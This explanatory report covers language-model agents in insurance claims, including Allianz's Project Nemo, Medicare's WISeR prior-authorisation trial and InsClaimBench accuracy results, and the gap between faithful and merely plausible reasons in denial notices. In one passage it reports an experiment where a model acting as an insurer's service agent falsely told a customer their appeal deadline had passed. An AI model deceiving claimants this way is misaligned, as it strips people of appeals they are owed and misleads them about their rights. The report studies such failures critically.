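# Autonomous agents in insurance claims handling and the duty to explain denials

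## Insurance decisions, denial notices and faithful reasons

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. A claim is a request for that payment. A denial is the insurer's refusal to pay or approve all or part of a claim, known in United States health law as an adverse determination. A denial notice is the letter or message in which the insurer announces the denial and gives its reasons.

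KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that insurers on the US federal marketplace for individual health plans denied just under one in five in-network claims in 2024, according to Becker's *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates*. Lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5% of those denials, a missing referral or prior authorization (approval of care before the patient receives it) for 9%, and administrative reasons for 25%. The government's public data list the largest group, 36%, only as "other", though patients may well have received a more specific reason by post.

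Insurers have long used software in claims decisions, and some now give parts of the work to language-model agents. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent uses such a model to plan steps, read files and operate other software to finish a task. An agent can also draft the denial notice, which will read well whether or not it describes how the system reached its result.

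### The life of a claim

A homeowner who comes back from holiday to a flooded kitchen starts a claim by telling the insurer what happened, a step known as notice of loss. In the next step, claims triage, the insurer sorts new claims by urgency, complexity and likely outcome, and routes each one to software or to staff. Salesforce's *Meet Claims Management*, a training page for users of claims software, calls this step "segmentation and assignment".

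Then the insurer investigates. It may ask for photographs and invoices, or send an adjuster to inspect the damage; a health insurer will ask for medical records. If something looks wrong, such as an invoice already used in another claim, a handler or software refers the file to fraud investigators. The referral takes the claim out of the ordinary process but does not deny it. After the investigation, the claim either returns to that process or is refused.

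The coverage decision comes next. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 synthetic claim files for testing language models, divides it into three questions that would also suit a human adjuster. The first is whether the contract was in force and this person can claim under it. The second is what happened and what caused it. The third is whether the coverage terms include that event and, if so, whether an exclusion applies. For the kitchen, most of the argument will be about cause, since a home policy may cover a burst pipe but exclude slow seepage.

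The insurer only then works out the amount, which is the cost of repair minus the part the policyholder has agreed to bear, up to the policy's limit. If the insurer accepts the claim but pays for only half the floor, it has denied the claim for the other half.

If an insurer refuses any part of a claim, it sends a denial notice, and the claimant can appeal. The number of rounds varies. In *David P. v. United Healthcare Insurance Company* (2023), a federal appeals case in the Tenth Circuit about a teenager's residential treatment, the health plan allowed two appeals within the insurer after the initial decision, then a review by an independent outsider. After these reviews, the claimant can sue.

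US regulators impose duties on insurers at most of these stages. The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law from the association of state insurance commissioners, lists practices that count as unfair if an insurer commits them flagrantly or habitually. They include ignoring a claimant's messages, refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, and failing to promptly give a "reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for a denial. Almost all states now have such rules, mostly derived from the model, according to *A Roadmap for 50 States* (Backus and Woodrow, 2021).

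Underwriting and prior authorization fall outside this sequence. In underwriting, the insurer decides before any claim whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. It may revisit that decision years later, alleging that the policyholder left something out of the application. *InsClaimBench* breaks that dispute into separate findings: whether the applicant disclosed truthfully, whether an omission was intentional or grossly negligent, whether it affected underwriting, and whether the insurer already knew. In prior authorization, a health insurer decides on coverage before treatment, so a patient who is denied may go without the care, whereas other claimants go without money.

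### Fixed rules, predictive models and agents

Insurers use AI for work ranging from marketing and underwriting to claims and fraud detection, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025). But "AI" covers software that works in very different ways, and the differences matter to anyone who has to explain a denial.

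Software with fixed rules follows instructions that a person wrote, such as rejecting any claim with a date of loss after the policy ended. It gives the same answer every time it processes the same file, and the reason for a denial is the rule that triggered it.

A predictive model outputs a score or estimate based on patterns learned from past cases. The Wisconsin regulator's definition refers to mining historic data to find patterns and predict outcomes. Fraud scoring is the standard use. Carpe's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz* describes a machine-learning tool of this type, Incognito, at the German insurer Allianz. A predictive model's output doesn't include reasons, so if it rates a claim at 0.87 for fraud, somebody still has to write the explanation.

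Allianz's Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, uses language-model agents to handle small claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer with A$250 of ruined groceries. One agent plans the work and another watches data security. Others check that the policy covers spoilage, that a storm hit the area, and that the claim shows no signs of fraud. A payout agent sets the amount. An audit agent then summarizes what the others decided, and a human employee reads the summary and makes the payment decision. The summary matters here because it is software's account of decisions that software made, and the employee may have little else to base the decision on.

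Real systems mix these types. For German pet insurance, Allianz uses text recognition to read invoices and AI models to check fields such as the date and policy number against its own records, and it sends uncertain cases to staff. In 2025 it processed 49.7% of these claims with no human step, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Most lawsuits over automated denials concern predictive models and older matching software, so a ruling in one of them does not automatically apply to agents.

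### Why insurers owe reasons

The most common use of a reason for denial is to correct a mistake. A claimant who learns that the insurer has the wrong date of loss can send a plumber's receipt showing the right one, but a claimant told only that the claim "does not meet the criteria" can only complain.

Even a true reason can be an inadequate explanation. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by seven fixed-rule systems for computer access and US public benefits. One family was refused public housing because its savings were above the limit and it owned a home, either of which alone would have barred it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, cited the savings. This was accurate, but a family that spent down its savings and applied again would be refused again because of the house. When a refusal had more than one reason, 37% of the explanations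 that fully named a true reason left the applicant unable to succeed by changing only what was cited. None of the systems was an insurance policy, but an insurance claim can easily be both late and subject to an exclusion, and an explanation that cited only one of these could mislead the claimant in the same way.

Reasons also let the claimant contest a denial. In *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026), the Ninth Circuit repeats the usual formula for employer health plans, that specific reasons allow a claimant to "prepare adequately" for further review and for federal court. The Tenth Circuit describes the intended exchange as a "meaningful dialogue", in which the claimant knows what evidence the insurer relied on and can respond to it before the final decision. It also lists more practical purposes, including fewer frivolous lawsuits and cheaper settlement.

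Stated reasons also constrain the insurer, because both courts hold the plan's administrator to the grounds it gave while handling the claim and reject new ones its lawyers raise later. Administrative law has a similar rule for government agencies. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) traces it to the US Supreme Court's concerns that agencies should answer for what they decided and that challengers should not have to respond to reasons that keep changing. The law firm Hinshaw warns that a judge can overturn a badly explained denial even if the denial was right.

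This discipline works by requiring the insurer to have a ground for denial when it decides. It weakens if software can take any refusal, search the policy and supply a plausible ground within seconds, before the notice goes out. A court that checks only for reasons added after the notice would miss this.

### Three questions about a denial

It helps, then, to ask three things separately about any denial.

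1. Is the denial correct under the policy, given the true facts?
2. Is the stated reason a valid ground, meaning one on which this policy allows the insurer to refuse?
3. Is the stated reason the one that produced the decision?

A stated reason that passes the third test is faithful. Brandes makes much the same distinctions for decision records in general, and points out that checking a record alone cannot establish whether it is true. In a trial with synthetic records, a false one passed every automatic check.

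A correct denial can cite a valid reason that is unfaithful because the insurer acted on a different one. Suppose that a driver reports a stolen car fourteen months after the theft, under a policy that allows twelve. A predictive model gives the claim a high fraud score, and the handler refuses it for that reason alone. An agent then drafts the notice, finds the deadline in the policy and cites it. The driver was not entitled to the money, and the deadline is a valid ground for denial. But the driver may still be harmed if the insurer routinely pays late claims with low scores, because the score is then why this driver was treated differently. The score may rest on an error or on something the law forbids insurers to consider, and the driver will never learn that it was used.

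A notice can also give the real reason for a denial that is wrong. For example, an adjuster might misread a date, conclude that a policy had lapsed before the pipe burst, and write that in the notice. Lapse is a valid ground for denial and was the adjuster's actual reason, but the policy had not lapsed. This is the least bad way to be wrong, since the claimant can see the mistake and prove it.

In the Ninth Circuit case, the stated reason for the denial was apparently sincere but still not a valid ground. Cigna, which administered the plan, refused to authorise an operation to replace two spinal discs. Every letter repeated that there were "not enough studies" and cited Cigna's internal policy, which classed the operation as experimental in all cases. The plan's governing document defined "experimental" differently and had no such blanket exclusion. A trial judge upheld the refusal by applying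 the plan's definition. The appeals court reversed because Cigna had never relied on that definition, and told Cigna to reconsider the claim under it. The surgery might still fail that test, so whether the denial was correct remained unresolved.

Sometimes the letters leave the third question open as well. In the Tenth Circuit case, the insurer first refused to pay because the father, David P., had not sought approval in advance. He replied that the plan did not require it and asked for a review of the medical need. The insurer dropped its first reason and refused again, this time saying that his daughter could have had less intensive treatment. This looks like a search for any reason that would hold up, but it could equally be the normal result of the medical review he had requested, and the letters do not show which.

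A false reason can also be convincing. In an experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played an insurer's customer-service agent under instructions that conflicted with the customer's interests. When a customer asked how to appeal the denial of an MRI scan, the model falsely replied that the plan allowed appeals but the deadline for this one had passed. Appeals do have deadlines, and the answer was polite and specific, so a customer without the plan documents would have had little reason to doubt it.

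### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. The usual source for this distinction in machine learning is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion piece about software that processes language. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. In insurance, a plausible reason is one that sounds right to a reader of the denial notice, whether or not it had anything to do with the denial.

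Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then attaches similar ones to another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the set-up makes them faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the same point about models that explain human choices: a system that combines a good predictor with a separate generator of persuasive explanations can pass most tests that people take as evidence of explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it with confidence.

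Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A claims manager who reads a hundred draft notices and finds them all sensible has therefore checked only their plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires some kind of intervention, such as a counterfactual test, in which the manager changes one fact in the file and runs the decision again to see whether the outcome changes.

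A correct decision also doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. In *InsClaimBench*, the six models made the right decision on whether to pay but misjudged at least one of the underlying rules in 48% to 67% of all cases. The researchers asked for the rule judgments and the decision in separate requests, so the figures cannot show what led to any decision. They do show that a notice based on a model's rule-by-rule answers could easily be wrong even when the model had decided the claim correctly.

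Human adjusters can also give reasons that don't reflect how they reached a decision. Wang cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. But an insurer can rerun software on an altered file as often as it likes, and it can't do that with an adjuster's original decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. That depends heavily on the software. A one-sentence explanation can be completely faithful for a fixed rule about late filing, but for a fraud score that draws on several hundred inputs, it can at best name the few that mattered most. Someone has to decide how many of those the claimant should see.

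## How language-model agents handle claims

An insurer can give the real reason in a denial notice only if it knows who or what made the decision. Some insurers use software only to answer adjusters' questions, while others let it pay claims that no employee sees. Allianz has described its Australian system, Project Nemo, in enough detail to follow a claim through it.

### Project Nemo, agent by agent

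Home contents insurance typically covers the spoiled food that Nemo deals with. The sums are small, with a threshold of A$500 according to Allianz, but many claims arrive at once after a storm, when staff are busy with more serious damage.

The customer files online, and seven agents go to work. Only four of them answer a question that a claimant might want to dispute.

| Agent | Question | A denial could follow if |
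|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the policy cover food spoiled in severe weather? | the customer never bought that cover |
| Weather | Did a weather event match the claim? | the records show no storm at that place and time |
| Fraud | Are there signs of fraud? | something in the claim looks false |
| Payout | How much is due? | the amount comes out below what the customer asked for |

The planner, cyber and audit agents run the process around those four. Allianz says a claim goes from filing to the employee's final review in under five minutes.

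In principle, this is a good design for explaining denials because each agent has a narrow question, so a handler can trace a proposed refusal to the finding behind it. That would not be possible with a single model that read the whole file and returned only "refuse". But the benefit depends on the handler seeing the separate findings as well as the audit agent's summary, and Allianz does not say whether handlers do. Suppose that Nemo finds no storm near a customer whose power failed because lightning hit a substation 40 kilometres away. If the summary reads "claim not supported", a handler who cannot see the weather finding has no reason to ring the customer and ask about the outage.

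Nemo's agents do not pay or refuse claims on their own. Maria Janssen of Allianz Services says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." In a later account, Allianz adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, whom it trains to challenge the software's recommendations. Managers also have dashboards that compare the agents' outputs with each claim's eventual outcome. These should show when staff keep overruling a weather agent, but not when handlers accept whatever the agents propose, because then the outputs and outcomes match.

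All the performance figures come from Allianz, and they are not entirely consistent. The main figure is an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. One account puts the old time at "four days or more" and the other at about seven days, and both put the new time at a day or less. An 80% cut from seven days would leave nearly a day and a half. Allianz Australia (2026), announcing an award for the system in April, was more cautious than its parent company, saying that Allianz had piloted Nemo in Australia and that it "has the potential to reduce" the time taken. Neither of the parent's accounts gives the share of claims that staff refused or how often customers complained, which would be more useful than the speed for judging denials.

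Allianz is considering similar systems for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. Food spoilage claims are among the easiest to assess because they can be settled mostly from the policy and weather records. Weather data cannot settle whether hail or age damaged a roof, so the employee who signs off on that claim will have much more to check.

### How much authority insurers give software

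The most limited use of a language model in claims handling is to let staff ask it questions. Allianz launched such a tool, Insurance Copilot, for Austrian motor claims in 2024. The adjuster still makes the decision, but can easily give a wrong answer from the tool as the reason for a denial, believing it to be correct.

Other assistants talk to customers. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that the US insurer already has one, Ask Allstate, that handles a variety of inquiries, and plans a more capable "personal agentic assistant" for early 2027. Chief executive Tom Wilson told analysts that the algorithms were still in testing. He described a product for people who would rather have a machine handle their transactions than phone the company, and did not mention any power to decide claims. The planned assistant will also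 work with assistants from other companies, so a customer's own software might someday read a denial notice before the customer does.

Nemo's agents go a step further by recommending a result, which a person adopts or rejects. Allianz declares the same limit for its January 2026 partnership with the AI company Anthropic, saying the two will build AI that "supports human decision-making".

Some software completes claims without human involvement. Allianz's German pet insurance system handles about half of claims this way and pays simple ones within a few hours. In prior authorization, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts tried an automated tool for hip and knee procedures and reported that it could process 88% of requests in real time. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites this 2022 figure from the insurer. The document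 comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

Neither of these is a language-model agent, as far as the published descriptions show. The pet system is an invoice checker, and the Massachusetts pilot dates from before agents were available to insurers. In these examples, the older and narrower software has more authority than the agents. This makes sense because an insurer can test software that checks an invoice date far more thoroughly than software that plans its own steps.

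Industry totals don't show these differences. CMS reports that in a 2025 NAIC survey of health insurers in 16 states, 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. That figure includes insurers that had not yet decided to use it. CMS also quotes a forecast by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises on such projects, that AI could automate 50 to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization.

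None of these organisations says it lets an agent deny a claim without human involvement. The best-known lawsuits over automated denials concern UnitedHealth's nH Predict and Cigna's PxDx, which use older prediction and matching methods.

### Approving without a human, but not denying

CMS has the most explicit rule. In its trial of prior authorization, called WISeR, private technology companies review doctors' requests. CMS wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a recommendation to refuse must come from "an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine", according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The same document describes a government pledge that the private plans known as Medicare Advantage will approve most requests in real time by 2027 and that a medical professional will review every clinical denial.

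Allianz does not say whether its fully automated pet claims include any refusals. If the software settles a €200 invoice for €150, the claim counts as fully automated, but by the usual definition the insurer has denied part of it.

Insurers have good reason to treat approvals and denials differently. If software pays for groceries that never spoiled, the insurer loses a few hundred dollars and can later look for the pattern in its own accounts. If software wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss and has to spot the mistake and find time to fight it. Denials, unlike approvals, also trigger duties to give reasons, and some US states require a human to make certain medical denials.

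The rule restricts software less than it seems to, because software that can only approve still determines which files a person sees. If it approves 80 requests out of 100, the clinician gets the other 20, knows the software didn't approve them, and may start to expect a refusal before opening the file. The software's failure to approve a request is also not a reason to deny it, since the software may have stopped because a scan was missing or a fax was illegible. A clinician who then has to write the refusal will pick a ground from the coverage rules, and the patient may never learn that a document was missing or illegible.

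### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to seek approval first. WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, changes this for a limited list of procedures in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies are the only participants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this differs from other programmes of CMS's Innovation Center.

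CMS picked procedures that it considers prone to waste or fraud and that already had written coverage rules. They include:

- epidural steroid injections for pain
- electrical nerve stimulators
- surgery on the neck and on arthritic knees
- skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal, but only in states with a local coverage rule for them

Emergency and inpatient-only services are outside the trial, as are services where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk.

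A doctor sends the patient's records to the company for that state, or to the regional contractor that normally processes Medicare bills, which forwards them to the company. CMS asks for "artificial intelligence, machine learning, algorithmic decision logic, etc." but does not prescribe particular software. The software could be anything from a language-model agent to a checklist, so evidence about WISeR is not necessarily evidence about agents. The software can approve requests that meet the coverage rules, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the rest. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

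The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also skip the request, perform the procedure and send the bill. A clinician at the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS calls a refusal at the request stage a "non-affirmation". A formal appeal is possible only if the doctor goes ahead with the service, bills Medicare and has the claim denied. Before providing the service, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay. When the main procedure has failed review, CMS also denies claims for associated services, or takes back money already paid for them, even though nobody has separately judged whether those services were needed.

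#### How the companies earn money

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For a refused request, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from the average amount that Medicare spends on the procedure in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness. The discount accounts for claims that the regular contractors would have refused anyway.

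Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the regular contractors used to deny 3% of claims for it. CMS would subtract 3%, leaving $1,940. If the payment rate were 10%, the company would earn $194 for each denial that stands, before the quality adjustment. It would earn nothing for an approval, and it would have to cover the cost of the review either way. By contrast, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that CMS pays its regular contractors for pre-payment reviews based on what the reviews cost.

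CMS has several safeguards against companies denying requests to earn more. It audits their decisions against the coverage rules and cuts the pay of companies that get too many wrong. It pays a company only once for denying the same procedure for the same patient within 120 days, however many times the company denies it, and each resubmission costs the company money. The company loses the payment if a later request succeeds or the doctor wins an appeal.

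The appeal safeguard looks weak to me only where patients give up, which is probably common.

 

An appeal is possible only if the patient has the procedure after a written warning about the bill and the doctor submits a claim for it. If the patient forgoes the procedure and lives with the pain, nobody appeals, and the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the error.

#### The first year

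Four of the six companies had early problems with paperwork. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent them between January and March 2026, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and it questioned the company's "denial patterns". Innovaccer, in Ohio, had not opened its online portal a month after it was due.

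Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults "did not affect the clinical review process". That may be true, but even if a clinician made a proper decision, the patient had no way of knowing the reason for it. A blank letter is a more basic failure than one that misstates the reason, because it gives no reason that anyone could check.

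The evidence on patients is more limited. An April survey of 16 hospitals by Washington's state hospital association found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Hospitals have an interest in the outcome, and a senator who opposes the programme published the results. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says that about 1,000 pages of released records include reports of patient harm. Cohen was writing for EFF, a critic of the programme, and Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

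The best outside figures are on the volume of treatment and come from a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. Over the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% in the six states, relative to other states. Untargeted services did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz (2026), a physician, notes in a summary of the study, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, that the data cover all patients, not only those on Medicare. Prior authorization clearly reduced treatment, but the figures can't separate useless injections from useful ones, refused requests from those doctors never made, or the effect of the AI from the effect of having to ask permission.

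WISeR's future is in doubt for other reasons. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee approved a spending bill that would end the programme's funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary law now funding WISeR expires on December 11, 2026.

### Insurers are still hiring claims staff

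State Farm's hiring plans suggest that agents are not about to replace claims departments. In September 2026 the US insurer said it would add about 3,000 people to its claims staff of 30,000 by the end of 2027, and hire 5,500 in all, including replacements for people who leave, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026). State Farm handles nearly 11 million claims a year, or roughly 370 per employee. That figure will fall as the staff grows unless the number of claims also rises by a tenth.

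State Farm attributes its hiring plan to growth and to claims getting harder because of new vehicle technology, different repair methods and worse weather. It is also using software, describing its approach as "Human + Digital" and promising faster claims service and data-driven underwriting. One insurer's hiring plan is limited evidence, and State Farm might have hired even more people without its new tools. But the plan suggests that, at least through 2027, software will take over less work than it leaves for people.

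Claims jobs may change more than the headcount. In *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?* (Snape, 2026), the claims chief of MSIG USA, a commercial insurer, expects technology to speed up adjusters' development considerably and says the standard for entry-level recruits is rising too. How adjusters develop matters for any system that ends with human review. Allianz sends possible refusals to experienced handlers, and handlers have usually gained their experience on the simple claims that agents now take.

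Hemenway (2026) reports in *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* that, on an August call, Wilson said Allstate's new AI platform should reduce expenses and could make claims more accurate. Allstate had not finished building the platform, and Wilson would not predict how much it would save. He also worried about language models that "break out on their own" and said that Allstate uses only internal ones.

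## How well models judge claims

Allianz's handlers and Medicare's clinicians review cases that software has already sorted, so the software's accuracy matters. Allianz's published figures for Project Nemo measure speed. Benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known answers, give better evidence of accuracy. In these tests, models answer most of the small questions in a claim correctly but often get the claim as a whole wrong.

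### How InsClaimBench works

*InsClaimBench* covers car, property and health insurance. Claims experts, working with language models, broke policy terms and insurance law into small true-or-false questions called atomic rules, such as whether the loss fell within a waiting period. The 3,780 files require 86,656 of these judgments, about 23 per file. The experts also wrote formulas that combine the answers into three findings, called modules, on the coverage questions described earlier: eligibility, cause and the policy's terms. The modules then determine the decision and the amount.

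The researchers give a worked example from health insurance. A patient is treated during the waiting period, which would normally bar the claim, but the policy makes an exception for accidents, and an accident caused the treatment. An exclusion also matches the facts, but an exception to it applies, so the claim is payable. The bill is 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is for expenses the policy doesn't cover and 10,000 has already been met by other compensation. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 of the remaining 12,000 and all of the last 2,000, a total of 7,000. A model that misses the accident exception will refuse the whole claim, and one that misses the half rate will overpay by 5,000.

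The files come in 375 families, each with a base file and an average of nine variants. Each variant changes the facts behind one rule so that the rule's answer flips, and keeps the unrelated facts the same. For each of the resulting 3,405 pairs of files, the experts' formulas determine exactly what should change and what should stay the same.

Six models then judged every file. The researchers asked about each rule, each module, the decision to pay or refuse, and the amount in separate requests. Four human claims experts did the same work on about a tenth of the families without seeing the reference answers.

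### Right on most rules, wrong on most files

The models correctly decided whether to pay or refuse in 74% to 80% of files, compared with 97% for the human experts. When the amount also had to be correct, the models' scores fell to between 48% and 73%. A payment that is too low is a partial denial, and the claimant may get no reason for it if nobody at the insurer knows it happened.

The last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, gives the expected share of files with no rule errors if each model's errors fell at random.

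| | Decision right (%) | Decision and amount right (%) | Single rules right (%) | Every rule in a file right (%) | Expected if errors were random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05 | 69.72 | 95.48 | 36.90 | 35 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29 | 73.15 | 94.58 | 31.96 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46 | 69.21 | 87.13 | 26.51 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64 | 64.88 | 91.85 | 26.43 | 14 |
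| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19 | 64.26 | 89.31 | 14.68 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23 | 47.54 | 91.48 | 15.03 | 13 |
| Human experts | 96.79 | – | 93.99 | 92.46 | 24 |

The gap between the third and fourth columns arises mostly because a file has about 23 rules, and one error is enough to make the file wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of rules correctly. If errors are independent, about 35% of files will have no errors (0.9548^23 ≈ 0.35), and the measured figure was 36.90%. Under the same assumption, a model would need to judge about 99.5% of rules correctly to get nine files in ten completely right.

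The errors of DeepSeek's model, by contrast, cluster in certain files. Random errors at the same rate would have left only 4% of files error-free, but 27% were. The errors cluster partly because the model repeatedly gets particular rules wrong. It misjudged one property-insurance rule in 77% of the files where the rule applied. An insurer can deal with this kind of error by giving that question to an adjuster or to fixed-rule software, but this doesn't work for errors that could occur on any question.

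The experts were slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6-Sol on individual rules, yet they got every rule right in 92% of files. Both figures can be correct only if the experts disagreed with the reference answers on most of the rules in the few files with errors. That looks more like a misread file, or a reference answer that a reasonable adjuster would reject, than ordinary mistakes, so the 92% deserves less weight than the 97% for payout decisions. Even on tidy synthetic files, two experts reading the same case gave different answers on about one rule in twelve.

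Every model did worst on medical claims, with 65% to 74% of payout decisions correct. Kimi-K2.6 was right on 87% of car claims and 70% of medical ones. Wrong refusals can also do the most harm in medical claims.

Every model also did worst on the module about what happened and what caused it, with 70% to 76% correct, while the experts did best on it, with 98%. Cause is the main dispute in a claim like the flooded kitchen, and errors about it are harder to detect from the final decision. When GPT-5.6-Sol got the cause wrong, its final decision was still correct 58% of the time, compared with 37% when it got the claimant's eligibility wrong.

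### When one fact changes

Each pair of files resembles an appeal, in which the claimant sends one new document and asks the insurer to look again. When a module's correct answer changed between the two files and a model had judged the first file correctly, the model got the module wrong in the second file 29% to 40% of the time.

The models did better on single rules. GPT-5.6-Sol judged a changed rule correctly in both files 84% of the time, but a changed module only 68% of the time. It often recognized the new fact but did not apply it to the finding that depended on it. Even when a model had judged all the changed rules correctly and set the first amount correctly, it set the second amount wrongly in 9% to 19% of pairs.

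Appeals may be harder to judge. The models read each file without seeing an earlier decision, but software that handles appeals might see the first decision and tend to repeat it.

### Correct denials with wrong findings

A model can reach the right payout despite a wrong finding about the claim, which the researchers call a masked module error. To count these errors, they took pairs of claim files that had the same correct payout but different correct answers for at least one module, and kept the pairs where the model got both payouts right. The model had misjudged a changed module in at least one of the two files in 27% of these pairs for Gemini-3.8-Flash, 34% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 68% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

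Almost all of these pairs seem to be denials. In the researchers' worked example, a claim is payable only if it passes all three modules. If one module changes from pass to fail and the amount stays the same, the claim must already have failed another module, so the correct payment is zero in both files. The exception would be a claim that is payable but worth nothing, for example because the policy's limit is used up. If the benchmark's other products follow the same logic, a masked module error means that the model correctly denied the claim but got a finding wrong.

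In two versions of the kitchen claim, the policy had lapsed before the water came in, so the insurer owes nothing. In one the pipe burst, and in the other the water seeped in slowly, which the policy excludes. A model might refuse both claims but find seepage in both. If an agent writes the notices from the model's findings, it may tell the homeowner with the burst pipe that the cause was seepage. The homeowner could pay a plumber to prove otherwise and still get nothing because of the lapse. The insurer could also lose a case it should have won if its notice cited only seepage and a court held it to that ground, as courts did with the plans in the employer health plan cases described earlier.

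A model can also miss a second ground for refusal. The notice will then give one reason and omit the other, like the public housing explanation that mentioned a family's savings but not its house.

The researchers counted a pair as an error if the model was wrong in either file, so the share of single files with such an error is lower, perhaps half as high. Each rate rests on only 111 to 147 pairs, and the pairs differ from model to model. The finding and the payout decision came from separate requests, so a wrong finding did not produce the decision. It does harm only when someone uses it to explain the decision. Using findings this way would be an obvious design for a system that writes notices, and Nemo's audit agent already summarizes the other agents' findings for its human reviewer.

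Exclusions are a particular weakness. In property claims, GPT-5.6-Sol was wrong 44% of the time about whether the contract excluded an expense. The rate was the same in files where it had made some rule error but still reached the right decision, so an insurer that checks only outcomes would miss these exclusion errors.

### How far the results carry over

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the claim files and was also one of the six models tested, which could have favoured it. To check, the researchers had a DeepSeek model generate the cases instead and tested the six models again. Accuracy on the decision to pay or refuse changed by no more than 1.09 percentage points in any of 24 comparisons. Accuracy on the decision therefore seems not to depend much on which model wrote the cases, but this is little evidence about the rules and modules.

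The comparison with human experts somewhat favors the experts, who had the text of the rules and the calculation rules in front of them throughout. The models got the rule texts only when judging single rules. For modules and decisions, they had only the claim file. Some of the 17-point gap between the best model and the experts may come from this difference, and an insurer could close that part by supplying the rules.

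Three of the models are "Flash" versions, built for speed and low cost, and Qwen3.5-27B is small, so stronger models would probably do better. However, even the two models with the best decision scores got at least one rule wrong in most files.

Other features of the test probably make it too easy. The inputs were text only, whereas a claim for a dented door or a damaged roof often depends on photographs. The files were also clean, but the researchers note that evidence in real ones can be missing, inconsistent or conflicting, and much of an adjuster's skill is in noticing that a document is missing and asking for it.

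Few other insurance benchmarks test both reasons and outcomes. According to *InsClaimBench*, InsLogicBench (2026) tests reasoning from case facts and policy clauses to a verdict, and Ins-MMBench (2025) tests predefined reasoning steps in particular insurance workflows. Neither tests the whole assessment of a claim, from individual rules to the amount payable.

### Running a whole medical review

An agent that handles claims at an insurer also has to find the right policy among hundreds, operate several programs and write up the result. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tests this in a simulation of American healthcare software. A third of its 75 tasks are utilization reviews, in which the agent works for the insurer. Playing every role itself, the agent takes in a doctor's request, checks the plan's policy, passes the case through nurse and physician review, and issues a decision. It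 cannot go back once it has passed the case on. It has a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the researchers wrote with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine.

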